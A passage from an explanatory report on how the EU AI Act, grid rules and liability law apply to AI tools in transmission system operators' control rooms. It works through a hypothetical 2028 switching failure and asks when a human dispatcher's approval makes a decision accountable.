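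According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. It is unclear whether a state-owned TSO such as TenneT counts as a public authority. A drawback of the exemption is that a TSO can avoid new obligations by leaving an old tool unimproved.

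### What TSOs asked for

On 5 November 2025, before the postponement, ENTSO-E told the Commission that its member TSOs were struggling with overlapping EU digital laws. A single control-room tool can come under the grid rulebook, the AI Act, cybersecurity law and the rules for critical entities, each with its own terms and authorities. ENTSO-E's technology guide, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, names the meaning of "safety components" as one source of legal uncertainty.

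ENTSO-E asked for:

- guidance written for real-time grid operation
- one common way to classify the safety risks of digital and AI tools
- reference methods and certification to close gaps in compliance
- clear liability rules for AI in control rooms
- safeguards to ensure that AI supports dispatchers and does not displace their oversight
- a description of the skills that dispatchers need to work with AI, and simulators for training and testing them

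The evidence on human checking best supports the request for simulators, because people in experiments became better at catching errors after they had seen the software fail. Software certification would also help a TSO that cannot inspect the code of a tool it buys, but it would not show whether the TSO's own grid model is correct.

The European Commission answered some of these requests in June 2026 with its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026). In it, the Commission promises guidance on high-risk AI and supervised test environments (regulatory sandboxes). A new group on AI safety in energy will share lessons from incidents and monitor high-risk uses. The Commission will also ask its ethics advisers for an opinion on governing AI in the energy system. However, the roadmap's chapter on trust and safety proposes no liability rules for control rooms, and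 its €10 million project for digital and AI skills is for staff at distribution companies, not TSOs.

### A switching plan that ends in a tripped line

Suppose that in 2028 a European TSO uses a congestion tool from a software company. At 16:40 the tool predicts an overload at 17:00 and proposes opening a busbar coupler, which should bring the busiest line down to 94% of its limit. The dispatcher tests the plan in the TSO's simulator, gets the same 94%, and orders the switching at 16:50. The line's actual loading climbs to 125%. It trips at 17:05, and a town loses power for 40 minutes. Investigators find that a maintenance crew had opened another switch that morning, but the grid model still showed it as closed.

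**The dispatcher** had to follow the TSO's procedures, check the plan and respond to the overload. The dispatcher did check the plan, but the simulator used the same faulty model as the tool, so the check could not reveal the error. If the procedures required nothing more, it is hard to see what the dispatcher did wrong at 16:50. The 15 minutes before the line tripped deserve more scrutiny, because an alarm should have gone off and reclosing the coupler might have helped.

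**The transmission system operator (TSO)** had to keep the grid within its limits and make sure the model included the crew's switching. It now has to restore supply and explain the failure. It keeps all these duties even if it bought the tool from another company.

**The developer** supplied a program that calculated correctly from wrong data. If the tool is high-risk, the developer must show that it was robust enough against such inconsistencies. Measured flows may already have differed from the model before 16:40, and investigators could reasonably ask why the tool raised no warning. If the TSO wrote the software itself, as TenneT did with GridOptions, the TSO also has the developer's duties.

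The national energy regulator examines whether the transmission system operator followed the grid rules, while a separate market surveillance authority supervises high-risk AI systems. The EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but a 40-minute outage in one town would probably not qualify.

A different cause would shift the responsibility:

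| What investigators find | Who could best have prevented it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The grid model had a switch in the wrong position | TSO | Whether the tool should have noticed that measurements did not fit the model |
| The tool skipped a fault check that its manual promised | Developer | How much the TSO can recover under its contract |
| The tool showed a warning that the dispatcher did not read | Dispatcher, or the TSO if the shift left no time to read it | How much time is enough |
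| The tool had failed in similar conditions before, and nobody told the dispatcher | TSO and developer | What each knew and had to pass on |

Compensation is the least settled part. The AI Act contains no liability rules, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on civil liability for AI. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the EU instead extended its product liability law to cover software, but that this law does not cover damage to the electricity network from a faulty AI tool. A TSO seeking compensation for such damage has to rely on national law, which differs between countries.

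The new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They allow individuals to claim for injury or damage to private property. If a defect in the tool caused a town resident's heating system to break, the resident might have a claim against the developer, although proving the connection would be difficult. A factory that lost 40 minutes of production could not use these rules. Whether the dispatcher faces any personal penalty depends on national employment and criminal law.

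### Whether a named person makes the decision accountable

Having a dispatcher approve a plan is useful because a certified person with the authority to refuse it reviews it before anything happens. The dispatcher can also tell investigators later what information was available, what the other options were and why this one seemed best. A trained agent can supply a log of its inputs and outputs, but it cannot take responsibility for the choice or be penalized by losing certification.

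These advantages disappear if the dispatcher has no real opportunity to check. Suppose a tool proposes a plan every 15 minutes during a 12-hour shift, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The dispatcher receives 48 plans and can check at most 36, even with no other work to do. The dispatcher therefore approves all 48 but leaves at least 12 without a proper check. If one of those causes an outage, blaming the dispatcher hides the TSO's decision to require more approvals than one person could give properly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

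It is fair to blame a dispatcher only if they had enough time, a source of information independent of the tool, a workable alternative and the authority to say no. The dispatcher in the 2028 case had time and authority, but no independent information. A TSO can check beforehand whether its dispatchers have all four. If they do not, the people who chose the tool, the staffing and the procedures should answer for the result. TSOs should therefore record those choices as carefully as they record a dispatcher's approval.

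The law leaves room for more automation than most TSOs use. Neither the EU's grid rulebook nor the AI Act expressly requires a person to approve each switching action, and RTE already runs local controllers that act without approval. TSOs have good technical reasons to be cautious with learned agents, but human approval is mostly their own policy.

The Commission's draft could also discourage TSOs from automating openly, because a tool that only advises is likely to fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that acts may not. A TSO may therefore avoid the duties on logging, accuracy and robustness by keeping an approval button, even if dispatchers approve almost every plan within seconds and the tool is in effect automatic. Regulators could detect this from records of how long dispatchers take to approve each plan and whether they reject deliberately bad plans in training.
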